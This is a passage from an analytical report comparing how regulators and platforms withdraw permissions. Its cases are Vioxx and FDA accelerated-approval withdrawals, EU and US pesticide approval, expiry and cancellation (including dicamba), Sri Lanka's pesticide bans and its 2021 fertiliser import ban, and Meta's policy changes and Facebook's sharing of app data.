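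In February 2001 the FDA prepared two reports on the possible heart risks of Vioxx. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* (Coca, Coca-Asensio and Esteban Bueno, 2022), scientists urged the agency to require a further safety trial, but it did not. In April 2002 the American label gained a precaution about the VIGOR results, and Health Canada issued a serious warning. Vioxx was still the tenth most prescribed drug in Canada in 2003.

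APPROVe, a trial of whether Vioxx could prevent colon polyps, ended the doubt about naproxen. It compared Vioxx with a placebo in about 2,600 people, and those on Vioxx had 1.9 times as many cardiovascular events. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004, without an order from the FDA.

Estimates of the harm from Vioxx vary widely. David Graham, a safety researcher at the FDA, and his colleagues wrote in The Lancet in 2005 that the drug had probably caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States. They applied the risk increases found in trials to the normal rate of heart disease and the number of American prescriptions. A year earlier, Graham had estimated about 28,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths, using the smaller risk increase he had found when he compared Vioxx with a rival drug, celecoxib, in a health insurer's records.

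*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the drug may have caused 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. That figure multiplies the 16 extra events per 1,000 patients in APPROVe by all 80 million users. It is almost certainly too high, because APPROVe's patients were meant to take the drug for three years and many ordinary users took it for a few weeks. In the paper's own data, risk rose clearly only after more than three months of continuous use. Many ordinary users were also older and sicker than the trial's patients, which would raise the true number, but probably not by enough to offset their shorter use. Graham's range for the United States is more credible, though it also applies trial risks to people unlike the trial's patients.

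In their 2026 study, Moslemzadeh and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how early health records could have revealed the risk. They compared 3,218 British Vioxx users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure between 1999 and 2004 with 10,745 similar users who had had no such event, and found that current users had an 18 percent higher risk than people who had stopped. They also compared each patient's use of Vioxx just before the event with the same patient's use in earlier months, which removes fixed differences between people, and found an 83 percent higher risk. When they repeated the analyses with only the data available at each anniversary of the launch, the comparison within patients gave a statistically clear signal after two years and the comparison between patients after three.

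The two-year mark fell in May 2001, six months after VIGOR was published, so the records would not have given the first warning. But they could have weakened Merck's explanation more than three years before the withdrawal, since neither analysis used naproxen as the comparison. However, the researchers knew which drug and which harm to look for, and a regulator who scanned every new drug for every possible harm would also get false alarms. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison within patients exaggerates risk while prescriptions for a drug are rising, which may be why it gave nearly a fourfold risk at two years and less than a twofold risk over the whole period.

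Merck agreed in November 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits over Vioxx, about 27,000 of them, without admitting fault. In 2011 it agreed to pay another $950 million and plead guilty to promoting the drug for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use. Vioxx brought in about $2.5 billion in its last full year on sale, so the 2007 settlement cost roughly two years of revenue.

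### Accelerated approval as a conditional permission

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, under pressure from patients who wanted earlier access to drugs for serious diseases. A company can win approval by showing that its drug affects a substitute measure, such as the share of patients whose tumours shrink, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. It must then run a confirmatory trial. This requirement is weaker than an automatic expiry date, which some pesticide approvals carry, because an accelerated approval stays in force until the company gives it up or the FDA withdraws it.

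For a long time the FDA rarely enforced the condition attached to accelerated approval. FDA's *Withdrawn*, a list of cancer uses that have lost accelerated approval, has no entry before 2011. It shows six withdrawals between 2011 and 2013, none in the next six years, and 25 between 2020 and November 2024. Part of the increase came from a review of cancer approvals whose confirmatory trials had failed. During that review, companies withdrew or planned to withdraw four uses, according to an FDA briefing paper. A withdrawal rate calculated in 2010 would have been zero, and a poor guide to whether the drugs worked.

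Unfinished trials also lower the withdrawal rate. The law firm Troutman (2024) counted 41 withdrawals among 315 accelerated approvals in all fields of medicine, or 13 percent, but nearly a third of the 315 had no final outcome. Leaving out unresolved cases raises the rate for cancer uses from 18 percent to 23 percent. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026) found two withdrawals among 105 conditional approvals in China that rested on trials with no comparison group. The American rate for such approvals was 14 percent. China's first withdrawal came only in 2024, and three-quarters of its approvals were still awaiting confirmation, so its rate will probably rise.

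Starting the confirmatory trial early seems to lead to faster withdrawal. In the companion study by Tibau and colleagues, the median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years for uses whose trial was already running at approval and 7.3 years for the others. The comparison rests on only 31 withdrawals, and the times in the slower group varied widely. A slow trial is also a bad sign for the drug, since drugs with a large benefit tend to finish their trials soonest.

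Meanwhile, patients take the drug. RAPS's *Study*, a news report, covers research into three cancer drugs that lost approval for some uses after failed trials. Between approval and withdrawal, more than a quarter of patients with the cancers concerned received one of these drugs instead of standard care. Use can begin to fall before an approval is formally withdrawn. Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, reports that prescriptions fell after a negative trial, even for drugs that stayed on the market for other diseases.

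### Avastin, Makena and Pepaxto

Most companies give up an accelerated approval when the FDA asks, though not always quickly. According to AgencyIQ's *Amid FDA scrutiny of accelerated approval, sponsors preemptively withdraw products*, the FDA asked GlaxoSmithKline in 2011 to withdraw Bexxar, a lymphoma drug whose required trial was unfinished, and the company did so in 2013, citing commercial reasons. By early 2024 the FDA had forced a withdrawal three times.

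The first case was Avastin, a cancer drug that the FDA approved for breast cancer in February 2008. Later trials found a smaller effect on tumour growth than the original study and no gain in survival. Outside advisers voted in July 2010 to remove the breast cancer use. The FDA proposed withdrawing this approval that December and did so 11 months later, after a public hearing. Avastin stayed on the market for other cancers, so doctors could still legally prescribe it for breast cancer.

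Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, took much longer to withdraw. The FDA approved it in February 2011, but the results of its confirmatory trial did not arrive until March 2019. The trial found no significant difference from placebo. The FDA's advisers voted nine to seven for withdrawal that October. The agency proposed withdrawal in October 2020, and the manufacturer demanded a hearing, which took place two years later. The final order came on 6 April 2023, 914 days after the proposal. *Accelerated Removal* (Gaffney, 2024) notes that the FDA had reviewed the drug for approval in only 207 days. Makena and its generic copies stayed on sale throughout, so the manufacturer had a financial reason to keep fighting even if it expected to lose.

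Congress changed the procedure in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The FDA can now use an expedited process on any of four grounds: the company has not pursued its required trial diligently, the trial has failed to confirm the benefit, other evidence shows the drug is unsafe or ineffective, or the company has spread false or misleading promotional material. The agency must first send the company a notice and an explanation, after which the company can meet with the FDA commissioner, or someone the commissioner appoints, and appeal in writing. The public can comment, and the FDA must publish a summary of the comments with its replies. The company can also ask for a committee of outside advisers if none has already considered the matter. The act sets no deadlines for these steps.

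The FDA first used the process against Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. Within ten weeks of approving Pepaxto in February 2021, the FDA had data from the confirmatory trial, in which patients on Pepaxto appeared to die sooner than those on the comparison drug. Advisers voted 14 to 2 in September 2022 that the benefits did not outweigh the risks. *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval* (Tobolowsky and Butler, 2024) describes the withdrawal that followed. On 7 July 2023 the FDA sent its notice to the manufacturer, Oncopeptides, and gave it 15 business days to say whether it would appeal and 30 days to do so. Oncopeptides appealed on 4 August, the FDA replied on 8 September, and the two sides met for two hours on 2 October. Peter Marks, the senior official who heard the appeal, ordered the withdrawal on 23 February 2024, 231 days after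 the notice. He refused to leave Pepaxto on sale for a narrower group of patients while the company did more research.

The table applies the yardstick to Vioxx and the three forced withdrawals.

| Measurement | Vioxx | Avastin for breast cancer | Makena | Pepaxto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to warning | 18 months, to publication of VIGOR | At most 29 months, to the advisers' vote | 8 years, to the confirmatory trial | 10 weeks, to the confirmatory trial |
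| Time to decision | 3 years 10 months | 16 months | 4 years 1 month | 2 years 9 months |
| Time to removal | Almost immediate | No fixed end, since doctors could still prescribe it | Almost immediate | None, since sales had already stopped |
| What remained | Pills in people's homes, and similar painkillers on the market | The drug itself, for other cancers | No approved version | No approved version |
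| Who paid | Patients who had heart attacks and strokes, and Merck | Patients and insurers, then the manufacturer | Patients and insurers, then the manufacturers | Patients in the first months, and Oncopeptides |

The new law explains only part of why the FDA took seven months to withdraw Pepaxto after formally proposing to do so, compared with 30 for Makena. The FDA was slower to make the proposal for Pepaxto, taking 26 months after the trial data arrived, compared with 19 for Makena. The law then saved time by sparing the FDA a second advisory committee, but Gaffney lists other reasons for the difference. The pandemic had occupied the officials who handled Makena, and Makena had determined defenders, who argued that withdrawal would hurt Black women more because premature birth affects them more. Oncopeptides had already stopped selling Pepaxto, and had asked the FDA in October 2021 to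 withdraw the approval before changing its mind three months later. Pepaxto's withdrawal also drew comments from only four members of the public.

How established each drug was probably mattered as well, since Makena had been on sale for eight years when its trial failed, long enough to gain regular prescribers, generic copies and supportive patient groups, while Pepaxto had been on sale for ten weeks. If it did matter, getting confirmatory results earlier speeds up withdrawals more than shortening the appeal does. The 2022 act also helps with this by letting the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

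The new process was still laborious. Richard Pazdur, then head of the FDA's cancer centre, said the Pepaxto withdrawal took more than 60 meetings (Pink Sheet, *New Accelerated Approval Withdrawal Process More Streamlined, Marks Says*). The FDA later removed Pepaxto from its list of approved products and, according to an FDA notice, will not accept applications for generic versions of it.

### Withdrawals in 2026

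Three cancer drugs lost accelerated approvals or left the market in 2026, all with the manufacturer's cooperation. In April the FDA removed a lymphoma use from the label of Xpovio, which remains approved for multiple myeloma. This was the first cancer withdrawal listed on the agency's website since 2024, according to BioCentury's *FDA’s April approvals include slimmer label for Xpovio, two NMEs* (2026). But the FDA lists a withdrawal only after publishing a formal notice or changing the label, and another drug had already left the market by then.

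On 9 March Ipsen (2026) announced that it was withdrawing Tazverik from all markets for both its uses, a lymphoma and a rare sarcoma. Independent monitors of a continuing lymphoma trial had advised that the risks might outweigh the benefits. According to American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Alerts on Increased Blood Cancer Risk with Tazverik*, 18 of the 318 trial patients on Tazverik (5.7 percent) had developed a new blood cancer. When the FDA approved the drug in 2020, the known rate of second cancers was 1.7 percent. The confirmatory trial showed, six years after approval, that the early studies had understated this harm.

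Zepzelca followed on 30 September, when the FDA withdrew its June 2020 approval for small cell lung cancer that had grown during or after chemotherapy. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that in the confirmatory trial of 724 people, patients on Zepzelca alone lived a median of 8.7 months and those on older chemotherapy 10.7 months. Severe side effects affected 35 percent of patients on Zepzelca and 64 percent of those on chemotherapy, so some patients may have had an easier time on a drug that did not lengthen their lives. The FDA withdrew the approval less than four months after the company announced the results, but patients had been taking the drug for six years. Zepzelca is still approved as a maintenance treatment in combination with another drug.

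A company can also win back a permission it has lost. Blenrep, a myeloma drug, lost its accelerated approval in February 2023 after it did no better than existing treatments in a trial. In late 2025, according to AACR's *FDA Approvals in Oncology*, the FDA approved it again as part of a combination, based on evidence that the combination worked better than standard treatment.

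## Pesticides: expiry, cancellation and sudden bans

European pesticide approvals, unlike accelerated drug approvals, expire unless the maker earns a renewal. American pesticide law is closer to the drug model, with most registrations (permissions) continuing until the company drops them or the regulator builds a case for cancelling them. Farmers on both continents fight many of the same weeds and insects, so comparing the two systems gives some idea of how much it matters whether approvals expire or continue by default.

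### Europe's review of 1,000 old pesticides

In 1993 the European Commission began to review all of the roughly 1,000 active substances, the ingredients that kill the pest, on sale in at least one EU country. Each country had approved them under its own rules, and the level of protection varied widely. For each substance, a company had to submit studies on the risks to consumers, farmers, people living near fields, groundwater, and animals such as birds and bees. If no company did, the substance came off the market, even if nobody had shown that it was harmful.

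The Commission finished the review in March 2009. Its announcement, reprinted in EUbusiness' *EU pesticide review programme* (2009), said that about 250 substances, or 26 percent, had passed. Another 67 percent were removed because companies submitted no dossier, submitted an incomplete one, or withdrew it. About 70 substances, or 7 percent, failed because the evaluation did not show that people could use them safely. In *Impact of European legislation on marketed pesticides*, Karabelas, Plakas and colleagues (2009) counted 704 withdrawals among 889 substances assessed. That is 79 percent, compared with 74 percent in the Commission's count, which started from a different total.

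Companies abandoned so many substances for two reasons, which the Commission did not count separately. A full set of safety studies is expensive, and many of the old substances sold in small amounts or competed with a better seller from the same company. Companies also save money by not applying when they expect a product to fail the review. The Commission saw this happen after 2011, when EU law ruled out, with narrow exceptions, substances classed as causing cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm. According to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EC) No 1107/2009* (2020), makers did not apply to renew 13 substances that met these criteria or seemed likely to.

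The share of products that were unsafe and removed by the review is therefore between 7 and 74 percent, and nobody can narrow it further. Some of the abandoned products were probably safe and useful, especially to growers of minor crops, and losing them is the main drawback of making companies prove their products safe. The main benefit is that regulators did not have to prove anything about some 670 substances that nobody was willing to defend. But the review ran past the directive's 2003 deadline, and substances awaiting a decision could stay on sale under national rules until the review ended.

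### Expiry dates that move

Under the regulation that replaced the directive in 2011, a first approval normally lasts ten years, or seven for hazardous substances that the EU wants farmers to replace. Between 2011 and 2018 the EU refused, withdrew or declined to renew 22 approvals because of health or environmental concerns, and it declined to renew eight more in 2019. Even with expiry dates, the number of approved substances rose from 427 to 484 between 2011 and 2018, though growers complain of a shortage of products.

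Approvals can outlast their expiry dates because the member states that assess renewal applications often run late. If a renewal isn't finished in time and the delay is beyond the maker's control, the Commission has to extend the approval, as the European Ombudsman explains in a case brought by Pesticide Action Network (PAN) Europe, a campaign group. The Commission acknowledged in its evaluation that these extensions can last several years, and that some substances stayed on sale during them and then failed the renewal assessment. It attributed the delays to a shortage of staff and money, partly because some member states charge applicants less than the work costs.

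The extension rule is fair to a company that applied on time, but it shifts the burden of an official delay from the company to the public, because a substance that will fail its assessment stays approved until the assessment is finished. Default expiry therefore needs a regulator with enough staff to meet its own deadlines. Otherwise approvals continue by default, which expiry was meant to prevent.

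The EU may soon give up part of this system. In December 2025 the Commission proposed open-ended approvals for many substances as part of a package to reduce paperwork. According to PAN Europe's *EU Commission retreats from worst plan*, a leaked draft would have given such approvals to up to 90 percent of approved substances. The published version kept reassessment for the most hazardous substances and those with gaps in their evidence. The European Parliament's *Simplification and strengthening of food and feed safety requirements* gives estimated annual savings of €335.6 million for businesses and €661 million for public authorities, though the package also covers animal feed, border checks and other matters.

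The Commission argues that renewals would become faster and better targeted. This is a serious argument because renewals now run late, and officials who spend less time on harmless substances have more time for dangerous ones. PAN Europe objects that the plan would accept harm first and evidence later. A researcher at the Ecologic Institute, a think tank, told the German broadcaster DW that risky pesticides would stay on the market longer. The main issue is who would notice a new problem, because a company seeking renewal must update its evidence, whereas under an open-ended approval someone else has to find a reason to review the substance again. Cancellation in the United States works roughly like the open-ended system.

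National governments agreed on a narrower version on 30 September 2026. Only low-risk substances would get unlimited approval, and most others would be approved for 15 years at first and 25 on renewal, according to The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* (2026). A substance approved for 15 years in 2027 and renewed on time would have its second full review in 2067. PAN Europe also criticises longer grace periods for products that lose approval in *EU Member States back weakening of pesticide safety* (2026). The European Parliament will not vote until 2027, according to Boursorama's *Pesticides* (2026), and 52 medical and scientific organisations from 16 countries have called for an independent assessment of the plan.

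### How EU bans leak through emergency authorisations

A substance can stay in use in Europe even after the EU has banned it. Article 53 of the EU's pesticide regulation lets a member state allow an unauthorised product for up to 120 days if a danger to crops "cannot be controlled by any other reasonable means" (quoted in Streissl, 2025, *Emergency Authorization Protocols and Related Public Consultation*). The number of these authorisations quadrupled between 2011 and the Commission's 2020 evaluation.

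Carisio, Simon Delso and Tosi (2024), in *Beyond the urgency*, found 3,173 emergency authorisations from 2017 to 2021 in the EU's public database. Twelve percent ran for longer than 120 days, and one, for a fungicide in Spain, lasted 40 months. In 37 percent of cases, the same country allowed the same substance for the same crop and pest again in a later year. Some of the supposed emergencies involved pests that had lived in Europe since the early twentieth century.

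Most of these authorisations did not bypass a ban. In 2021, 62 percent allowed a new use of a product already authorised in the country, and another 17 percent allowed an unauthorised product whose active substance had EU approval. Governments seem to use the procedure partly to avoid delays in ordinary authorisation, and partly for minor crops that companies do not seek to cover. The remaining 21 percent involved a substance that the EU had not approved.

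Neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides highly toxic to bees, are the clearest case of governments authorising banned pesticides. The EU ended outdoor use of the three main ones in 2018, but governments kept granting emergency authorisations for them, mostly as a coating on seeds. PAN Europe's *Banned pesticides still in use in the EU* found 236 emergency authorisations for 14 of the 24 banned substances it checked between 2019 and 2022, nearly half of them for neonicotinoids. In 2020 the Commission barred Lithuania and Romania from granting any more for neonicotinoids after the EU's food safety authority found theirs unjustified. In January 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that no member state could use Article 53, the emergency provision, to allow seeds treated with products that the EU had expressly banned. Several governments then asked for a meeting, and officials from 24 governments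 attended, according to the European Commission's *Informal Technical Meeting on emergency authorisations* (2023).

Less is known about the harm from this leakage. Carisio and colleagues found nine studies that tested bees, honey, pollen and similar samples for these unapproved substances, and four of them detected some. Illegal spraying could explain some of those detections. Emergency exemptions are still worth having, since a new pest can destroy a harvest before the normal procedure ends. The problem is repeated renewal, because a 120-day permission granted every spring is in effect an ordinary permission with less scrutiny. The United Kingdom allows at most three renewals.

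### Cancellation in the United States

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) registers a pesticide if it will not generally cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", a test that weighs harm against economic benefit. Since 1996, residues on food have had to meet a stricter standard, a reasonable certainty that they do no harm. The EPA must review each pesticide periodically, but a registration does not normally lapse if the review runs late.

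To cancel a registration against the company's wishes, the EPA first notifies the Department of Agriculture and a panel of scientific advisers and responds to their concerns. The company can then demand a hearing before an administrative law judge and appeal the result. At the hearing, the company formally has to show that its product meets the legal standard, but the EPA must present its evidence for cancellation first. The EPA must also consider restricting the product instead, and explain how cancellation would affect farm production and food prices. The product stays on sale throughout, as Makena did while its manufacturer fought the FDA.

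In *The USA lags behind other agricultural nations in banning harmful pesticides*, Donley (2019) traced what happened to 508 active substances used in American farming since 1970. His results look very different from the European review's.

| Outcome | EU review, 1993–2009 | United States, 1970 to about 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Substances counted | about 1,000 | 508 |
| Passed or not cancelled | 26% | 74% |
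| Dropped by companies or expired | 67% | 19% |
| Rejected or cancelled by the regulator | 7% | 7% |

Regulators in the United States and Europe rejected about the same share, 7 percent. Nearly all the difference comes from products that companies chose not to defend, so the burden of proof seems to have mattered mainly through those choices. The matching rejection rates are partly a coincidence, though, because the American total covers a much longer period and includes some products that lost their registration over unpaid fees or missing studies. The United States also had a milder version of the European filter after 1988, when companies had to supply new data and pay higher fees, and voluntary cancellations rose.

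Of the 134 American cancellations, 97 were voluntary or the result of an expired approval. The EPA decided the other 37 itself, only five of them after 2000. Donley works for the Center for Biological Diversity, which campaigns and sues for stricter pesticide rules, but he took his counts from public records and acknowledged their weaknesses. The main one is that "voluntary" covers very different situations. The maker of the insecticide mevinphos gave it up only after the EPA made clear that it was about to suspend the product.

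When a company agrees to withdraw a pesticide, the EPA avoids a court case, but the company gains power over the timing. A typical phase-out takes one year. In 2010, after finding that aldicarb posed unacceptable risks to infants, the EPA let the manufacturer produce it for four more years and allowed another four to finish the phase-out. Companies also tend to give up products that no longer earn much. All ten farm organophosphates (insecticides that attack the nervous system) that companies gave up after 2002 were already in steep decline. In 2016 American farmers used 322 million pounds of pesticides that the EU had banned or was phasing out, 27 percent of their total.

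The EPA can get a pesticide off the market when it insists. It forced out the insecticide carbofuran after 2009, although the manufacturer took the case as far as the Supreme Court. In 2016 it cancelled flubendiamide after the maker refused to withdraw it, despite having promised to do so if later studies showed serious harm. In August 2024 it suspended the weedkiller DCPA at once because of the danger to unborn babies, its first emergency suspension in almost 40 years.

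A court overturned the US ban on using chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that may harm children's brain development, on food crops. The EPA had planned the ban under Obama, but Trump's first EPA administrator, Scott Pruitt, dropped the plan in 2017. A federal appeals court then ordered the agency to act, and in August 2021 it revoked all the limits that made chlorpyrifos residues legal in food, which ended its use on food crops from February 2022. Farm groups sued, and in November 2023, less than two years after the ban took effect, a different appeals court struck it down because the EPA had not properly considered keeping 11 crop uses that its own staff had identified as potentially safe. A partial ban that allowed those uses might have survived. The old limits returned, and in December 2024 the agency proposed to revoke all of them except those for the 11 crops.

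### Dicamba and the stocks that outlive a ban

Farmers have used dicamba, a weedkiller, since the 1960s, mostly before planting because it also kills many crops. Monsanto then developed soybeans and cotton that tolerate it, and in November 2016 the EPA approved new dicamba products for "over-the-top" use, meaning farmers could spray them over the growing plants. Dicamba evaporates easily in summer heat and drifts, so it can damage ordinary crops on neighbouring land. By October 2017 state officials were investigating more than 2,700 complaints, and Kevin Bradley, a weed scientist at the University of Missouri, estimated that dicamba had damaged 3.6 million acres of soybeans.

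The first approval was cautiously designed to expire after two years. The EPA then approved the products for two more years with extra restrictions. On 3 June 2020 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, voided the second approval. It found that the EPA had understated some risks and ignored others, including conflict between neighbouring farmers and pressure on farmers to buy tolerant seed just to protect their own fields.

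The ruling came in the middle of the growing season, when farmers had already planted the seed and bought the spray. The EPA estimated that about 4 million gallons of it were in farmers' sheds or the supply chain. American law lets the EPA decide what happens to these "existing stocks" of a cancelled pesticide. Five days after the ruling, it ordered an end to most sales but let farmers and contractors use what they already had until 31 July. The groups that had won the case asked the court to stop this use, but the court refused.

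That October the EPA approved over-the-top use again, for five years. On 6 February 2024 a federal court in Arizona voided this approval too, because the agency had not given the public the required chance to comment. The EPA responded with a more generous order for existing stocks. Dealers could sell products already packaged and released for shipment, and farmers could spray them until dates that varied by state and crop, the last being 30 July. Farmers therefore had dicamba for nearly the whole 2024 season, and the ruling took full effect only in 2025.

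Letting people use up existing stocks can spare farmers who bought the product legally from losing their money, and it avoids the risks of recalling and destroying millions of gallons of weedkiller. But in 2020 the court had voided the approval because of how the EPA assessed damage from spraying, and the stocks order allowed another summer of that spraying. The case for allowing it is stronger when the fault is procedural, as in 2024, than when the problem is harm. The EPA's emergency order on DCPA allowed no use of existing stocks.

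On 6 February 2026, two years after the Arizona ruling, the EPA re-registered three dicamba products for the 2026 and 2027 seasons. This was the fourth approval of over-the-top use since 2016, according to the National Agricultural Law Center. EPA (2026) called its conditions the strongest in the agency's history, and according to CropWatch's *EPA Implements Strongest Historical Protections for Over-the-Top Dicamba Use on Soybean, Cotton* (2026), they halve the amount a farmer can use each year. The National Family Farm Coalition (2026), which opposes the decision, points out that the new label drops a 100-foot buffer for endangered species and the June cutoff date, so farmers can spray in July and August. Both descriptions can be true, because a lower dose in hotter weather may drift more or less than a higher dose in cooler weather.

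Opponents went back to the Ninth Circuit on 20 February (Jenkins, 2026, *Groups Sue EPA Over New Dicamba Labels*). Many growers in the Mississippi Delta had chosen their seed months earlier (Delhom, *Dicamba reapproved as Delta growers already locked into seed decisions*). This entrenchment recurs every spring, when farmers commit themselves before the courts or the EPA have settled what is legal, and their commitment becomes an argument for leniency. It also explains why the expiry dates achieved so little. They gave the EPA a regular opportunity to refuse, but the agency wanted to keep the product available, and only the courts withdrew it. Dicamba itself never left the market because, as the EPA stresses, the dispute concerned one way of using it.

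### Sri Lanka's phased bans

In the early 1990s, pesticide poisoning accounted for most suicides in Sri Lanka, which had the world's highest suicide rate in 1995. The rate fell from about 47 per 100,000 people that year to 24 in 2005, according to *Prospective policy analysis*, a study of how researchers influenced the country's policy. In 1995 and 1998 the government banned three insecticides that had often caused severe poisoning. It phased out two more insecticides from 2008 to 2010 and the weedkiller paraquat from 2009 to 2011.

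*Suicide prevention through means restriction* used police records from 1989 to 2015 to measure the effect of the later bans. It used the trend from 2001 to 2010 to estimate how many people would have died from 2011 to 2015 without the bans, and compared this with the actual deaths. Over those five years, the rate of pesticide suicides fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000, while the rate from all other methods rose only from 9.9 to 10.1, so people evidently did not switch to other methods in large numbers. In 2015 there were about 937 fewer pesticide suicides than the earlier trend predicted (95 percent confidence interval 574 to 1,389).

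A weakness of the method is that anything else that changed around 2011 could also have affected the rate. Sri Lanka's civil war had ended in 2009, and its 1998 suicide prevention strategy covered medical treatment and legal reform as well as pesticides. A general improvement in people's lives should have reduced suicides by every method, though, and suicides by other methods did not decline. Better hospital care is a more serious alternative explanation, since it would save poisoned patients in particular. *Case fatality of agricultural pesticides after self-poisoning in Sri Lanka*, which followed patients admitted to hospital, found that survival after poisoning with most individual pesticides had improved over time, probably because of better care.

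*Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues, 2024) covers 79,780 patients treated for self-poisoning and helps to separate the two explanations. After bans on highly hazardous pesticides, the share of poisonings that involved pesticides fell by 18 percent and the death rate among those patients fell by 67 percent. After bans on pesticides of low toxicity, the number of poisonings did not fall and the death rate rose. Better medical care alone would not explain why the death rate fell after one kind of ban and rose after the other. The rise probably happened because banning a mild product leaves more dangerous ones in its place, so a badly chosen ban can increase deaths. Researchers quoted in *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka* estimate that suicide has fallen by 70 percent since 1995, saving 93,000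 lives, and attribute this mostly to pesticide regulation. Part of the fall is probably due to the other changes.

The bans do not seem to have hurt farming. *Do Targeted Bans of Insecticides to Prevent Deaths from Self-Poisoning* (Manuweera, Eddleston and colleagues, 2008) compared national farm output before and after the bans of 1995 and 1998 and found no drop in yields. The cost of growing rice fluctuated, but the changes did not coincide with the bans. National averages could hide losses on particular crops or farms. But the result is plausible, because the hospital research found that pesticides for the same farming job differ greatly in how dangerous they are to people, so farmers usually had a safer alternative.

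### Sri Lanka's overnight import ban

In 2019 Gotabaya Rajapaksa campaigned for president on a promise to move Sri Lankan farming to organic methods over ten years. Instead, his government decided in late April 2021 to ban imports of synthetic fertilisers and pesticides, and the ban took legal effect on 6 May, as farmers were planting one of the year's two rice crops. The government cited public health, but it was also running out of foreign currency, and fertiliser imports cost a lot. The country could not produce nearly enough organic fertiliser to replace the imports.

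Farmers protested, and the government began to make exceptions within months. In late November 2021 it lifted most of the ban. The main rice harvest in early 2022 was more than a third smaller than the previous one, and the government promised rice farmers about $200 million in compensation.

The ban caused only part of the loss. World fertiliser prices rose steeply in 2021, and Sri Lanka's shortage of dollars kept imports low even after they became legal again. The government could no longer pay its foreign debts in April 2022, and the ban was only one of the causes. The harvest also suffered mainly from a lack of fertiliser, so it is weak evidence of how farmers would manage without particular pesticides. Still, the ban left many farmers without fertiliser when that crop needed it, and it contributed to the later shortages because suppliers had stopped ordering.

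| Measurement | Dicamba over growing crops | Sri Lanka's phased bans | Sri Lanka's import ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to warning | Less than a year, to the crop damage of 2017 | Uncertain, but severe poisonings were common by the 1980s | No single warning, since the ban covered hundreds of products |
| Time to decision | About 3 years, to the first court ruling | Roughly a decade or more, to the 1995 ban | Not measurable for the same reason |
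| Time to removal | 8 weeks in 2020 and nearly 6 months in 2024, each followed by a new approval | Up to 3 years for each product in the later bans | Days for new imports, but the government lifted most of the ban after about 7 months |
| What remained | Stocks, tolerant seed and other uses of dicamba | Other pesticides, some of them still quite toxic | Fertiliser and pesticides already in the country |
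| Who paid | Farmers with damaged crops, and growers who had bought the seed | Families of those who died before the bans, and sellers of the banned products | Farmers, consumers and taxpayers |

The import ban collapsed at least partly because Sri Lanka's farmers still had to grow rice and no available substitute could replace the banned fertiliser in time. India shut down its online gaming companies just as abruptly, but their customers could simply stop playing. The earlier pesticide bans removed a few products at a time, chosen because they killed people and farmers had alternatives, whereas the import ban removed nearly everything at once.

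## Platform rule changes: Facebook's data access and the Open Game License

A regulator needs a formal procedure to cancel a pesticide, but an online platform can withdraw a permission by editing a web page. Its users and the companies that build products on it have usually accepted terms that let it change the rules, so they can do little to contest a change except appeal to public opinion.

On 7 January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced and published looser rules on hateful speech. The new rules let users call gay or transgender people mentally ill, which the old rules had prohibited. Meta also announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme, in which outside organisations had rated posts since 2016. The programme continued until April because Meta first had to build a replacement, while the speech rules needed only new text.

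### How often the rules change

Outsiders can follow such changes only if somebody keeps the old versions. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, created the Platform Governance Archive in 2021 to keep the policies of Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Instagram. A later version allows daily monitoring, and the archive now also collects the policies of generative AI services. Companies rarely provide such a record themselves. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026), a review of six platforms that offer romantic AI companions, found that only Grok let the public see earlier versions of its terms of service. Several of the six treated continued use as consent to new terms.

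The available counts suggest that platforms change their rules often. Decode Democracy's *All Change No Fix* found 321 policy changes at nine platforms around the 2020 American election, 110 of them at Facebook and 65 at Twitter. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026) found 4,717 large rewrites of the rules of individual Reddit communities, which volunteer moderators write, between 2011 and 2023. The number rose over time, though part of the rise may reflect Reddit's growth. One surge came in early 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, although Reddit itself had not changed any policy.

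The Reddit study describes the trend as governance becoming more complex. Meta's 2025 changes instead loosened restrictions, so a long-run trend is a poor guide to what one company will do next. Neither count gives a reversal rate like those for drugs or laws, because neither tracks how many of a fixed set of permissions the platforms later withdrew.

Bad publicity seems to prompt many of the changes. Researchers who combined the archive with news coverage from 2005 to 2021 found that sustained negative coverage predicted changes to user policies at Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Facebook gave way to its critics as early as February 2009, when it restored its old terms of service on the eve of a complaint from the privacy group EPIC, according to EPIC's *Facebook's 2011 FTC Consent Order*.

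### What Facebook let apps collect

EPIC filed a complaint that December, warning that Facebook was giving outside apps access to users' data without their knowledge. Facebook had opened its site to such apps in 2007. When someone installed a game or quiz, the app asked that person for permission to collect data. Facebook then also gave the app data about the person's friends, who had not installed it and were not asked for permission.

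The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) lists 30 kinds of data that apps could collect about a user's friends, including birthdays, photos, check-ins and work history. Facebook shared nearly all of them by default. People could refuse only through a setting on the page for managing apps, which anyone who used no apps had little reason to visit, and very few changed it. These are the government's allegations, and Facebook settled before a court ruled on them, but many are based on the company's internal documents.

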